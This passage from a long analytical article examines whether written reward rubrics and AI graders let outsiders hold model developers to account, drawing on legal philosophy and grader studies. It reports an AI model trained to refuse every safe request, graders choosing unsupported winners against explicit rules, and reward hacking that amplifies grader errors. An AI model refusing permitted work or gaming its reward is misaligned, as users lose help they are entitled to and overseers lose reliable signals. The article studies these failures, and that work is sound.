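The legal philosopher Lon Fuller worked out this logic for governments. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides every case without rules. He keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, words them so that nobody understands them, contradicts himself, demands the impossible and changes the rules too often. Finally, his officials don't apply the rules he announced. Fuller calls this last failure a lack of congruence between the rules as announced and the rules as applied.

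An observer can establish a failure of congruence only by comparing the announced rule with what the officials did. If Rex announces no rule, his subjects can call a decision cruel or foolish, but they can't show that it broke a rule. Critics of a developer that trains only on a learned reward model are in much the same position. They can complain that the chatbot lectures people, but they can't show that the reward departed from the developer's standard, because the developer never stated one.

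Readable reward criteria aren't the only route to accountability. A developer could publish a standard for the finished model and leave the reward opaque, and outsiders could then allege a breach from the model's answers alone. But they would know only that something had gone wrong somewhere in training. With the criteria and access to the grader, they could trace which part of the reward had failed, and so what the developer needed to fix.

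Fuller's theory applies only partly to reward criteria. He based duties on reciprocity, so that a citizen's duty to vote, for example, loses its force if the citizen knows that nobody will count the ballot. A policy in training usually never sees the criteria, so it can't plan its conduct around them as a taxpayer can with a tax code. The people who rely on the published criteria are outsiders who have made no bargain with the developer. Fuller's work therefore supports a point about detecting breaches more than a claim that developers owe anyone congruence between their published criteria and their practice.

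A later remark by Fuller extends the argument. In a sentence from the book's 1969 edition, quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2021), he says that a government must also honor the expectations people reasonably form from how it has handled situations that no announced rule covers. Graders decide many such situations. If a developer published a few thousand verdicts along with its criteria, outsiders would come to expect similar verdicts in similar cases, even where no criterion clearly applies. They could then object to an inconsistency without pointing to a broken rule.

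Fuller also argued that people can recognize a bad thing without agreeing on a perfect one. If a workmate asks for a hammer or the nearest thing to it, he wrote, you know that a screwdriver or a length of rope won't do, even if you don't know what the job is. He therefore thought that people could judge departures from satisfactory conduct more objectively than approaches to excellence. This suggests that outsiders can more easily enforce rubric criteria that set a minimum or name a fault ("criticizes the user's moral values") than criteria that describe an ideal ("shows wisdom").

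### Clear cases and doubtful ones

A rule can constrain the person who applies it even if some cases are left to that person's discretion. Critics say that a grader's discretion makes the rule empty, since the grader decides what the words mean. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart dealt with a version of this worry in 1958, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is open to argument. Hart held that general terms have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of rules their open texture. An official has to use discretion in the penumbral cases, but one who lets cars into the park has broken the rule.

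The rules in OpenAI's paper have a core in this sense. Mu and colleagues define judgmental language as language that criticizes the user's request or their moral or ethical values, and give the example "That request is reprehensible." A grader that marked that sentence as nonjudgmental would be wrong on any reading. Whether "I'd encourage you to think about who this could hurt" is judgmental is penumbral, and an auditor who disagreed with the grader about it would show only that the case is hard.

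Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked Hart's account of rules. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it's doubtful that Hart's rule against vehicles in the park forbids this one. Fuller concluded that readers recognize even the easy cases by thinking about what a rule is for. *Declaring Law* (2025), a law journal article, describes his eighth principle as administration consistent with the rules' purpose, which fits this view.

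The same problem arises with the criterion "The response contains a short apology." A model translating a letter may write "I'm sorry" because the letter's author did. The response then contains an apology, but the criterion exists to make refusals polite, and this response isn't a refusal. If Fuller is right, auditors who want to allege a breach need to know a criterion's purpose as well as its wording. Developers can easily explain the purpose. OpenAI's classification prompts already described the policy to the grader, and the same description would help a human reader.

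Hart and Fuller disagree less than they seem to about what matters for accountability. Defenders of partly readable criteria need only show that most informed readers would agree on some cases, whether those readers rely on the criteria's wording or their purpose. The criteria don't have to settle most of the grader's verdicts, although the defenders' case is stronger the more verdicts they settle.

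### Explaining, questioning, judging

Spotting a breach is only part of holding someone to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition precise enough to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable.

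The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The obligation to explain can be legal, informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The consequences can be informal too. Bovens mentions ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still often get wrongs put right, and the former European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose public image and career were ruined by publicity about alleged nepotism. But he insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

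He also says that transparency is not enough, because a document can be public without any particular body scrutinizing it. Under this definition, a developer that posts its rubric on a website but answers no questions about it has been transparent, but nobody has held it to account. The table shows how much a published rubric contributes to each part of the relationship.

| What accountability needs | With a learned reward model only | With published criteria and a grader |
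|---|---|---|
| An obligation to explain | Must come from law, contract or custom | The same |
| Conduct to explain | A score without stated grounds | A verdict on a named criterion |
| Questions the developer can answer | Which responses score higher | Also whether a verdict fits the criterion, and if not, what went wrong |
| A standard for judging | The forum has to bring its own | The developer's own words |
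| Possible consequences | Must come from law, contract or publicity | The same |

Published criteria help most with the three middle rows, because they let the forum judge a developer by the developer's own standard. If a journalist writes that a chatbot is preachy, the developer can reply that tastes differ. But if the developer's own criterion penalizes judgmental language, the journalist can quote it, and the developer has to explain the verdict or admit the error.

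The case is weakest in the first and last rows. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", applying standards, and being able to impose sanctions. A rubric supplies a standard, but the facts are in the grader's verdicts, which developers seldom publish. The ability to impose sanctions depends partly on laws that treat published statements as enforceable.

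Written criteria may also change who is accountable. In a Duke University dissertation, Castro Araújo (2026) describes formalizing decisions as an attempt to change how an organization distributes thinking, accountability and trust. In a learned reward model, the standard comes from the choices of many annotators, none of whom is responsible for the whole. With a rubric, someone at the company writes or approves it, or decides to let a language model write it, and someone chooses the grader. Auditors and others who oversee the company can question those people.

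### The model that refused everything

The best-documented failure of opaque reward criteria is OpenAI's over-refusal accident, in which a model trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The accident seems to support written rules, though some of its details weaken that argument and others strengthen it.

Mu and colleagues noticed the problem after their first reinforcement-learning run on the human data. The safety score alone would not have revealed it, because a model that refuses everything produces no disallowed content, and this model had scored "perfect" on safety. The problem arose because the labeled examples for safe requests included too few low-ranked refusals, while high-ranked refusals were three times as common. The researchers replaced one of the flawed responses to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had prepared,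 and trained again.

An explicit list of rules would have shown an outsider that the team wanted the model to comply with safe requests. Rule-Based Rewards puts that preference directly into the reward calculation. When the policy refuses a safe request during training, the rules lower its reward, even if nobody has collected a matching example. The team could also have used the rules to decide what to test. With Rule-Based Rewards, the researchers check before reinforcement learning starts whether the total reward ranks ideal responses above flawed ones, as defined by the rules. The team could have run the same comparison on the faulty reward model before training, and it would probably have exposed the fault. Such a test is also possible with an opaque network, but somebody has to think of it.

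The list would not have shown the fault itself. The annotators knew the content and behavior policies, had labeled similar prompts for months, and had detailed guidelines for scoring responses from 1 to 7. An auditor who read those guidelines would have found nothing alarming. The guidelines did not specify how many safe requests should come with an example of a refusal, and few auditors would have thought to look for that.

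Rule lists have concealed the same kind of fault. When Mu and colleagues kept the rules fixed but changed the size of the grader, models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. With the smallest graders, the reward seems to have mainly encouraged refusing. Weights set by hand also generally led to more needless refusals than fitted weights. So even with the right list, an auditor could have been looking at a model that refused far too much.

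Even after the repair, the model trained on human safety labels refused about 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation, against about 3% for the model trained with rules. The model trained with rules was also safer. None of its responses contained disallowed content, compared with 2.7% of the other model's. These figures come from the team that was proposing the rules, and its own researchers did the human evaluation, though they didn't know which model had written each response. The accident shows that a team with good written instructions and full access to its own data can miss a gross fault in a learned reward model until training is over, but one case can't show how often this happens.

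### When abstractions serve well

Writers on administration such as Scott and Power describe how formal systems fail. In *When Formality Works* (2001), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe took up the neglected question of when they succeed. He argues that governing by abstract plans can work remarkably well if the plans are self-correcting and keep up with the reality they govern. Dobbin's (2004) review of the book sets out three conditions for this. The abstractions must represent the problem and its solutions well enough to guide action, which Stinchcombe calls cognitive adequacy. The people subject to them must be able to understand them. And feedback must update them, creating a "trajectory of improvement".

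His first case is the architect's blueprint. A good blueprint is detailed about the parts that keep the building up and vague where a subcontractor knows better, such as the wiring layout. By that standard, a rubric's vagueness isn't a fault in itself. OpenAI's rules for refusing a request for malware specify whether the model should apologize or criticize the user, but leave the wording to the model. An inspector can ask whether the developer was precise about the right things, but only if there are written criteria to inspect.

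Developers can revise readable criteria much as English judges revised commercial law. Max Weber had argued that capitalism needs law that is certain, yet English commerce flourished while judges kept reinterpreting the law. Stinchcombe's explanation is that commerce kept changing too, so a fixed law would soon have been out of date. When Mu and colleagues improved the prompt for a proposition, the change took effect for all their data at once, whereas new instructions to annotators could mean discarding labels and collecting them again. They also added their rules to the repaired but still overcautious reward model, and needless refusals fell by 16%. But faster correction helps outsiders only if they can see it. A developer that revises its criteria every week without saying so repeats Rex's error of changing the rules too often, and its critics will allege breaches of a text it no longer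 uses.

Current rubrics meet these conditions unevenly. OpenAI's 21 propositions are communicable in Stinchcombe's sense, but a set of several hundred thousand machine-written criteria is hardly communicable, though a reader can sample it. Feedback from outside the company is rare because few outsiders have seen the verdicts a grader gives during training.

Stinchcombe's chapter on bond markets poses a small problem for defenders of readable criteria. Standard categories made English public debt, and much later American home mortgages, easy to trade because buyers no longer inspected the individual loans. Critics of readable criteria fear that auditors will likewise accept verdicts without checking them individually. Dobbin also points out that Stinchcombe chose his cases because formality had worked in them. A developer can learn from the book what a good rubric would need, but it gives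 an auditor no way to estimate how likely a given rubric is to be good.

### Stated reasons and the actual computation

Most defenders accept several limits. Mu and colleagues say that their method suits behavior that people can break down into explicit, easily judged rules, and that it would be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. For those tasks they recommend combining the rules with a learned reward model for the qualities that are hard to define, which leaves part of the reward as opaque as before. They also warn that replacing human feedback with a language model's reduces human supervision and may amplify the model's biases.

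The explanations a forum can demand have a subtler limit. Language models readily generate reasons for their verdicts, so a developer might naturally answer a complaint with the grader's written explanation. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Michele Loi (2026) shows why this is risky. He studies how chat models rate the strength of arguments, which resembles grading, though the ratings weren't training rewards.

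In the study Loi draws on, models rated fixed texts that he attributed to different organizations. GPT-6 Sol gave one national-security argument an average of 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument received 0.74 and 0.72 with the same attributions. The effect of the name therefore depended on the text, so the model wasn't simply giving one group lower scores. Some of the written evaluations included doubts about whether the source would have taken such a position, and Loi thinks these doubts affected the score for the argument's strength. In an earlier, smaller audit, he found that one model's explanations of its ratings relied on opposite principles in different conversations, once that an argument should stand on its merits whoever makes it, and once that it's important to consider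 the source.

Loi concludes that stated reasons still have value. He proposes a transparency principle that a system should make its stated reasons available for examination but keep them distinct from a verified account of the computation that produced the rating. "You cannot correct what you cannot see," he writes. Critics can object to a stated reason, as Loi does when he objects to the mixing of two separate judgments, but the reason doesn't establish what caused the score. He learned about causes by changing the name above an identical text and checking whether the score changed.

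A forum in Bovens's sense should therefore keep the criterion, the grader's explanation, and evidence of what actually affects the verdict as separate records. The explanation gives the forum something to question, but if the developer offers it as proof that the grader applied the criterion, the forum should also ask for evidence of what affected the verdict. Defenders of partly readable criteria can accept this and still argue that such criteria improve on a typical learned reward model, which provides neither a criterion nor an explanation.

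### Whether a misleading map is worse than none

Critics can argue that a misleading rubric may be worse than none, because auditors who would otherwise have tested the model may read the rubric instead.

Without rubrics, auditors would usually still have other criteria to read. OpenAI's annotators worked from written guidelines, and a developer that trains a learned reward model this way can publish its guidelines. These would reassure an outsider at least as much as a rubric, but they are further from the reward, because they affect it only through the annotators' choices and a network trained on those choices. The over-refusal accident happened under such guidelines. Giving up rubrics would leave this source of false assurance in place.

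When a rubric really is the only text, the outcome depends on how many auditors it lulls. Suppose an auditor without criteria has a probability p of finding a given fault, and one who uses the criteria to design a test has a higher probability q. A share s of auditors read the criteria and then skip the test. Publication helps if

(1 − s) × q > p

so the break-even share is s = 1 − p/q. With invented values of 0.8 for q and 0.3 for p, publication finds more faults unless the text lulls more than 62.5% of auditors. If auditors without the criteria would have found the fault 60% of the time anyway, the limit drops to 25%. Critics are therefore on strongest ground with faults that are easy to find from behavior alone, such as refusing everything. Defenders do best with faults that nobody would look for without a written standard.

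That calculation treats each auditor separately, but a published rubric has many readers, and one suspicious reader may be enough. If the text reassures 90% of readers and 20 people read it, the chance that at least one still runs a test is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This is optimistic, since readers influence one another and the test may require access that only the developer can grant. Still, a reassuring text should do less harm when a developer publishes it to everyone than when the developer shows it to one hired assessor.

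Omitted criteria are a harder problem. An outsider can catch a grader ignoring a written criterion, but has no verdict to dispute if the developer never wrote the criterion. Readers can still notice the gap and ask about it, which they couldn't do with a reward model that has no written criteria. Whether they do depends on what they already know about the subject.

The objection also holds when someone reads the criteria once, makes a single decision and can't test them. A hospital manager who sees a reassuring medical rubric, has no access to the grader and signs a five-year contract bears the risk of false assurance without the benefit of being able to allege a breach. Without the rubric, the manager might have insisted on a trial.

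## How far the written criteria settle the grader's verdict

A user asks a chatbot how to get to campus. Response A names two options, walking and the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Response B recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric's four criteria are that the response names two travel options, mentions travel cost, selects one option, and uses at most 12 words. A meets the first two criteria and B meets the last two. Nobody would dispute these verdicts, but the rubric still doesn't determine which response is better.

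In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give two sets of weights for this example, both consistent with the rubric. If options and cost count for 0.35 each and the other two criteria for 0.15 each, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

An auditor who had read this rubric and agreed with the grader on every criterion could not have predicted the winner. So a grader can have discretion both in interpreting a single criterion and in weighing criteria against one another. Researchers have begun to measure both, mostly using fixed responses, which don't adapt to the grader as a policy's responses do in training.

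### When a rubric settles a comparison

Pan and colleagues define exactly when a rubric justifies a winner. Let x_k be the difference between the two responses on criterion k. It is +1 if only A meets the criterion, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal. Let W be the set of all weightings that the rubric permits, where the weights in each add up to 1. Under a weighting w, A's lead over B is

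w · x = Σ w_k x_k

The next step is to find the smallest and largest values of this lead across all weightings in W. If the smallest is above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if the largest is below zero, B does. A verdict that passes this test has specification support. In the travel example, x is (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither verdict has support. A grader that names a winner anyway has added a premise about which criteria matter more. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the grader doesn't declare the premise. They use the term only for the output and make no claim about what happens inside the model.

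They also prove that narrowing the permitted weightings never reverses a comparison that was already settled, and it may settle others. So if a developer published even rough limits on its weights, readers could work out more of the results.

Labels limit the possible weights but don't determine them. Suppose response A meets only a criterion labeled "Essential", while response B meets only one labeled "Important" and one labeled "Optional". A wins if the weights are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but B wins if they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, even though both sets give "Essential" the most weight and "Optional" the least. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues chose, the responses tie.

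### Graders that choose a winner anyway

To test whether graders notice when the criteria don't settle which response is better, Pan and colleagues generated simple tasks such as comparing two numbers or converting units. Five yes/no criteria covered correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair of responses, both correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but only A includes the required supporting facts and only B keeps to the word limit. Of the 4,200 pairs, 1,345 had a conflict like this, in which each response met at least one criterion that the other failed.

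In the main test, the graders could not misread the responses because they never saw them. They received a list of which response, if either, had the advantage on each criterion. Their instructions were to pick a winner only if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, to answer "underdetermined" for every conflict, and not to infer weights, priorities or a majority rule.

With their reasoning mode off, six open-weight models broke the ban in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. All six made no errors on the other 2,855 pairs, so they could follow the rest of the rule. The researchers then swapped the labels A and B in every pair and ran the test again.

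| Grader, reasoning off | Conflicts in which it chose a winner | Chose the same response after the exchange | Chose the same label after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.9%) | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 | 766 |

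Only about a quarter of the unsupported verdicts (577 of 2,233) favored the same response in both orders. All 577 went to the response that was ahead on more criteria, a majority rule the instructions had banned. The rest depended at least partly on presentation order. GLM-4-9B mostly picked whichever response had a particular label. An auditor looking for this grader's hidden priorities would have found few.

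Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. In a further test, three open-weight models that wrote out intermediate steps before answering broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They made no mistakes on 3,402 control cases, so they weren't just declining to choose. Two of the three, Qwen3-8B and EXAONE-4.0-32B, were among the six that had failed. An auditor would want to know whether the grader's reasoning was on during training, since a developer grading millions of responses can save money by turning it off.

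The commercial model GPT-6.1-sol then judged the responses themselves. Given the explicit rule, it chose no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicts. Given a rubric that said nothing about trade-offs, it chose one in 176 of the same 400, although its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of these, or 29.8% of all 400, it gave no premise that would justify the choice. (The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.)

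How much this matters in training depends on whether a formula or the grader combines the criteria. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards and the explicit weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues used both combine them with fixed weights, so the grader never has to settle a conflict. An auditor can see the trade-off if the developer publishes the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader give a single overall rating, which leaves the trade-off to the grader.

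### How often principles conflict

Pan and colleagues created their conflicts on purpose, and they warn that their samples don't show how common conflicts are in practice. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues looked for conflicts in two public collections of human preference judgments, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. They define alignment discretion as the latitude annotators, human or automated, have to decide which response is better, and they propose ways to measure it.

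One method compares an annotator's choice with the response each written principle would favor on its own. There is consensus if all the relevant principles favor the same response, conflict if at least two favor different responses, and indifference if no principle clearly bears on the choice. Annotators need discretion in cases of conflict and indifference. An annotator who picks the other response despite a consensus is using discretion arbitrarily.

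Buyl and colleagues illustrate how principles can conflict with the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce patients' anxiety. One candidate response lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumor as possible causes, and another gently refers the user to a doctor. Annotators who rank the three principles differently will prefer different responses, and each can truthfully say that they followed the principles.

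The researchers found that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses the study in terms of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, notes that conflict and indifference made up more of the data than one might expect. It describes the arbitrary choices as annotators misreading or ignoring the text. On that account, clearer writing would close only part of the gap between written and enforced principles.

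Criteria seem to conflict less often in data where people scored the responses themselves. Pan and colleagues also analyzed HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared two responses on four criteria and then named an overall winner. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, so the criteria determined a winner without any weights. When people named an overall winner in these cases, they chose the other response less than 1% of the time. These figures may overstate how far the criteria settle the verdict, because the same people supplied both the criterion scores and the overall choice, and someone who likes a response may score it higher on everything. Still, the share of cases that the criteria leave open clearly varies a great deal with the criteria and with who applies them.

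Buyl and colleagues also found that reward models trained on human annotators' choices could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had noticeably different ones. A developer that replaced its annotators with one of these three models could change which principle takes priority without changing the text. The researchers warn of "alignment-washing", a process that creates a false sense of ethical compliance, and critics of readable criteria fear something similar.

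The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which apply all or nothing, from principles, which have weight and can be outweighed by other principles. The criterion "The response contains a short apology" looks like a rule, but in a weighted sum it works more like a principle, because a response can fail it and still win.

### Different graders, the same text

Graders also use discretion in deciding whether a response complies with a text at all. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. They generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and collected answers from five OpenAI models. Three evaluators, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the complete specification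 and judged whether a response was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. Those figures overstate how well they agreed, because evaluators who guessed would also agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

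κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average pair of evaluators agreed on about 72% of the responses. Evaluators flagged 40% of responses on average, so two evaluators flagging at random at that rate would have agreed 52% of the time (0.40² + 0.60²). Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, as Zhang and colleagues report, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

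The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The evaluator o3 found nothing false in it and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the specification's requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the refusal under a passage that lets the assistant push back politely, while Claude 4 Sonnet applied an exception that lets users transform their own material. No evaluator was consistently stricter than the others across contexts.

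The verdict also depends on how a developer combines several evaluators. In the scenarios on which the OpenAI models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of evaluators had to flag a response, and 49.4% of the time if one was enough. An auditor who saw only the first rate would judge the same specification very differently from one who saw only the second. The requests were built to be hard, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail on ordinary ones.

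Graders can produce similar averages and still disagree on individual responses. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer's model meets the developer's own published guidelines when that same model does the judging. The scores were 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google, and they changed little when three judges from different companies replaced the developer's own. These averages don't show whether the judges agreed on each response. In the stress test, the shares of responses that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged were one percentage point apart, but the two disagreed on 23% of individual responses. A policy learns from the reward for each response, so an auditor who compared only averages could wrongly conclude that training with either grader would produce the same model.

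Ahmed and colleagues also found that OpenAI's guideline on refusals, which asks for a brief apology and a short statement of inability without preaching, was straightforward to evaluate. But another guideline misled the judges. It tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid being prescriptive and to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. A careful reader might have predicted these bad verdicts from the detailed wording, which left the judges little room, but would probably also have thought that they defeated the guideline's purpose.

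Legal systems have dealt with similar problems for much longer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025), the study whose judge models disagreed so often about "humanity's benefit", lists the devices that courts and agencies use to limit discretion. Courts follow precedent, strike down rules too vague to guide anyone, and rely on canons, which are standard principles for reading statutes. Legislatures leave a record of what they meant. Constitutional AI, the training method that He and colleagues examined, has no comparable devices and draws one principle at random for each comparison, so even someone with the full list of principles could not tell which one produced a particular verdict.

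They give an example in which GPT-4 changed its reading of a rule within a single conversation. The model controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After a passenger reported a deadly outbreak and a lockdown, the model shut a couple in the elevator to protect them. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let them out because further confinement might do more harm. The law had not changed, and both decisions rest on defensible readings of it.

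### Verdicts that depend too little on the response

A grader can also fail to change its verdict when it should. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grade answers to HealthBench's medical questions. They then trained a second model to predict those verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers.

The predictor's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88. This measure averages its success rates on criteria the grader marked as met and on those it marked as unmet, so always guessing the same verdict would score 0.50. Its plain accuracy of 83% to 90% was less impressive, because always naming the more common verdict would have been right 78% to 89% of the time on the larger medical set. Some of the predictability is also no cause for concern, since a criterion that asks for an unusual detail will usually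 go unmet, whoever grades it.

To rule out that explanation, the researchers took 493 criteria and had another model write one answer that met each criterion and one that violated it. A good grader should pass the first answer and fail the second. The grader did so for 37.7% of the pairs, did the opposite for 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict for 44.4%. If the difference between the answers had no effect on the verdicts, the first two results would have been about equally common, so it had some effect, though a weak one.

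The grader did worse when the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. Its verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Mostly it marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet. A small model wrote the pairs, which may have caused some of the failures even though the researchers checked them by hand.

This result complicates the claim that auditors cannot predict verdicts from the text. Auditors could have predicted many of this grader's verdicts because those verdicts did not depend on the response. Predictability counts in a developer's favor only if the verdict also changes when the response does.

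A 7-billion-parameter model is a weak grader by current standards, and older evidence shows how much a grader's strength matters. In 2024, Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the same propositions for Rule-Based Rewards, the largest about the size of GPT-4.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Average accuracy on the propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
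| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

On yes/no questions, the smallest grader did worse than chance. The largest grader's 93.6% accuracy is somewhat inflated because the team had tuned its prompts on the same hand-labeled responses. Even at that accuracy, a grader would judge all ten propositions in a ten-item rubric correctly only about 52% of the time if its errors were independent.

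Policies trained with the smaller graders made the needless refusals already described, but the share of safe responses was about the same for every grader size. Refusal style was good with the smallest graders, worse with mid-sized ones and good again with the largest. An auditor who checked only safety and refusal style might have approved a policy trained with a very poor grader.

### What narrower criteria, stated trade-offs and stronger graders leave open

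Developers can reply that narrower criteria, rules for resolving conflicts, and better graders are known remedies for these failures. The evidence partly supports each remedy.

Narrow criteria are easier to interpret consistently. He et al. used a procedure to revise ambiguous rules until a panel of models disagreed less about them. They also added instructions for interpreting the rules, similar to the canons that guide judges. Both changes significantly reduced disagreement on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. However, critics of ambiguity collapse point out that agreement on a contested word may only hide the choice of one meaning over another.

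A developer that splits one broad criterion into many narrow ones creates more ways for the criteria to conflict. If each of d criteria can favor response A, response B or neither, there are 3^d possible patterns, and in 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1 of them at least one criterion favors each response. These conflicts account for 2 of the 9 patterns with two criteria, 180 of 243 with five, and about 97% with ten. Real responses aren't spread evenly over the patterns, and only 32% of the pairs that Pan and colleagues generated with five criteria had conflicts. Still, splitting criteria to make them easier to read makes more of the outcome depend on their weights.

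Stating the trade-offs makes this discretion visible, and publishing a formula with numerical weights removes it from the grader entirely. Partial statements achieve less: when Pan and colleagues assumed that correctness matters at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as everything else, they settled only 496 of their 1,345 conflicts. In HUMAINE, they limited each of the four weights to between 0.20 and 0.40, which settled 756 more comparisons. These results differed from people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for comparisons that needed no weights. An auditor can see from a stated trade-off what the developer decided, but people may not agree with it.

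Where the developer states the trade-offs also matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the choices of 24 language models in moral dilemmas, a different task from grading. Giving each model a prompt with its own ranking of 16 values didn't reliably bring its choices into line with that ranking, and often made the match worse. Earlier work they cite found that such prompts helped considerably with three values but only slightly with six. If graders behave similarly, a developer would do better to put its priorities into the formula than into the grader's instructions.

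Stronger graders follow rules well, as GPT-6.1-sol's 400 correct answers under an explicit rule show. Their remaining discretion is mostly in how they score the individual criteria. Pan and colleagues tested this with MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They selected 23 pairs where all four people agreed on every criterion and the criteria conflicted, and told the graders not to name a winner in such cases. GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 16 of 45 valid presentations, and three open-weight models did so more often. Each time, the model's own criterion scores showed no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly to scores that differed from those all four people had given. The sample is small, but stating the rule better would not have helped.

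People differ from one another in the same way. In a test with no language model involved, Pan and colleagues applied the no-trade-off rule to each MultiPref rater's own criterion scores. The result differed from that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the rate rose to 28.8%, and using a single other rater's scores raised it by about as much.

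An auditor who scores the responses personally is like one of those other raters. On criteria as broad as helpfulness, the auditor should expect to disagree with the grader often, even if the grader applies the criteria in good faith. Such disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a breach, but disagreement about whether a response contains an apology would be strong evidence.

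## Whether training keeps rewarded behavior in line with the written criteria

A grader makes a fixed number of mistakes on a fixed set of responses, but training shifts the responses toward whatever the grader has credited before. Suppose the grader wrongly credits one response in a hundred because it contains a certain phrase. Training makes that phrase more common, so the grader makes the same mistake more often even though the grader itself has not changed.

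Many developers of rubric-trained models use the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often 16, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If 15 of 16 responses earn 0.50 and the other earns 0.51 because of the phrase, that response's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. Its advantage would be the same at 0.60, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. In real groups the other rewards vary too, which weakens the effect, but a small undeserved credit can still matter a lot when the responses are otherwise alike.

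Small increases also compound. With invented numbers, if each training step raises the odds of the phrase by 3%, it goes from 1% of responses to about 79% after 200 steps. A developer who had tested the grader on hand-labeled responses before training would have recorded an error rate of 1%.

### How much new credit is undeserved

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at the data company Scale AI, measures how much reward hacking happens in practice. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a cheap, weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a stronger, more expensive grader (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else.

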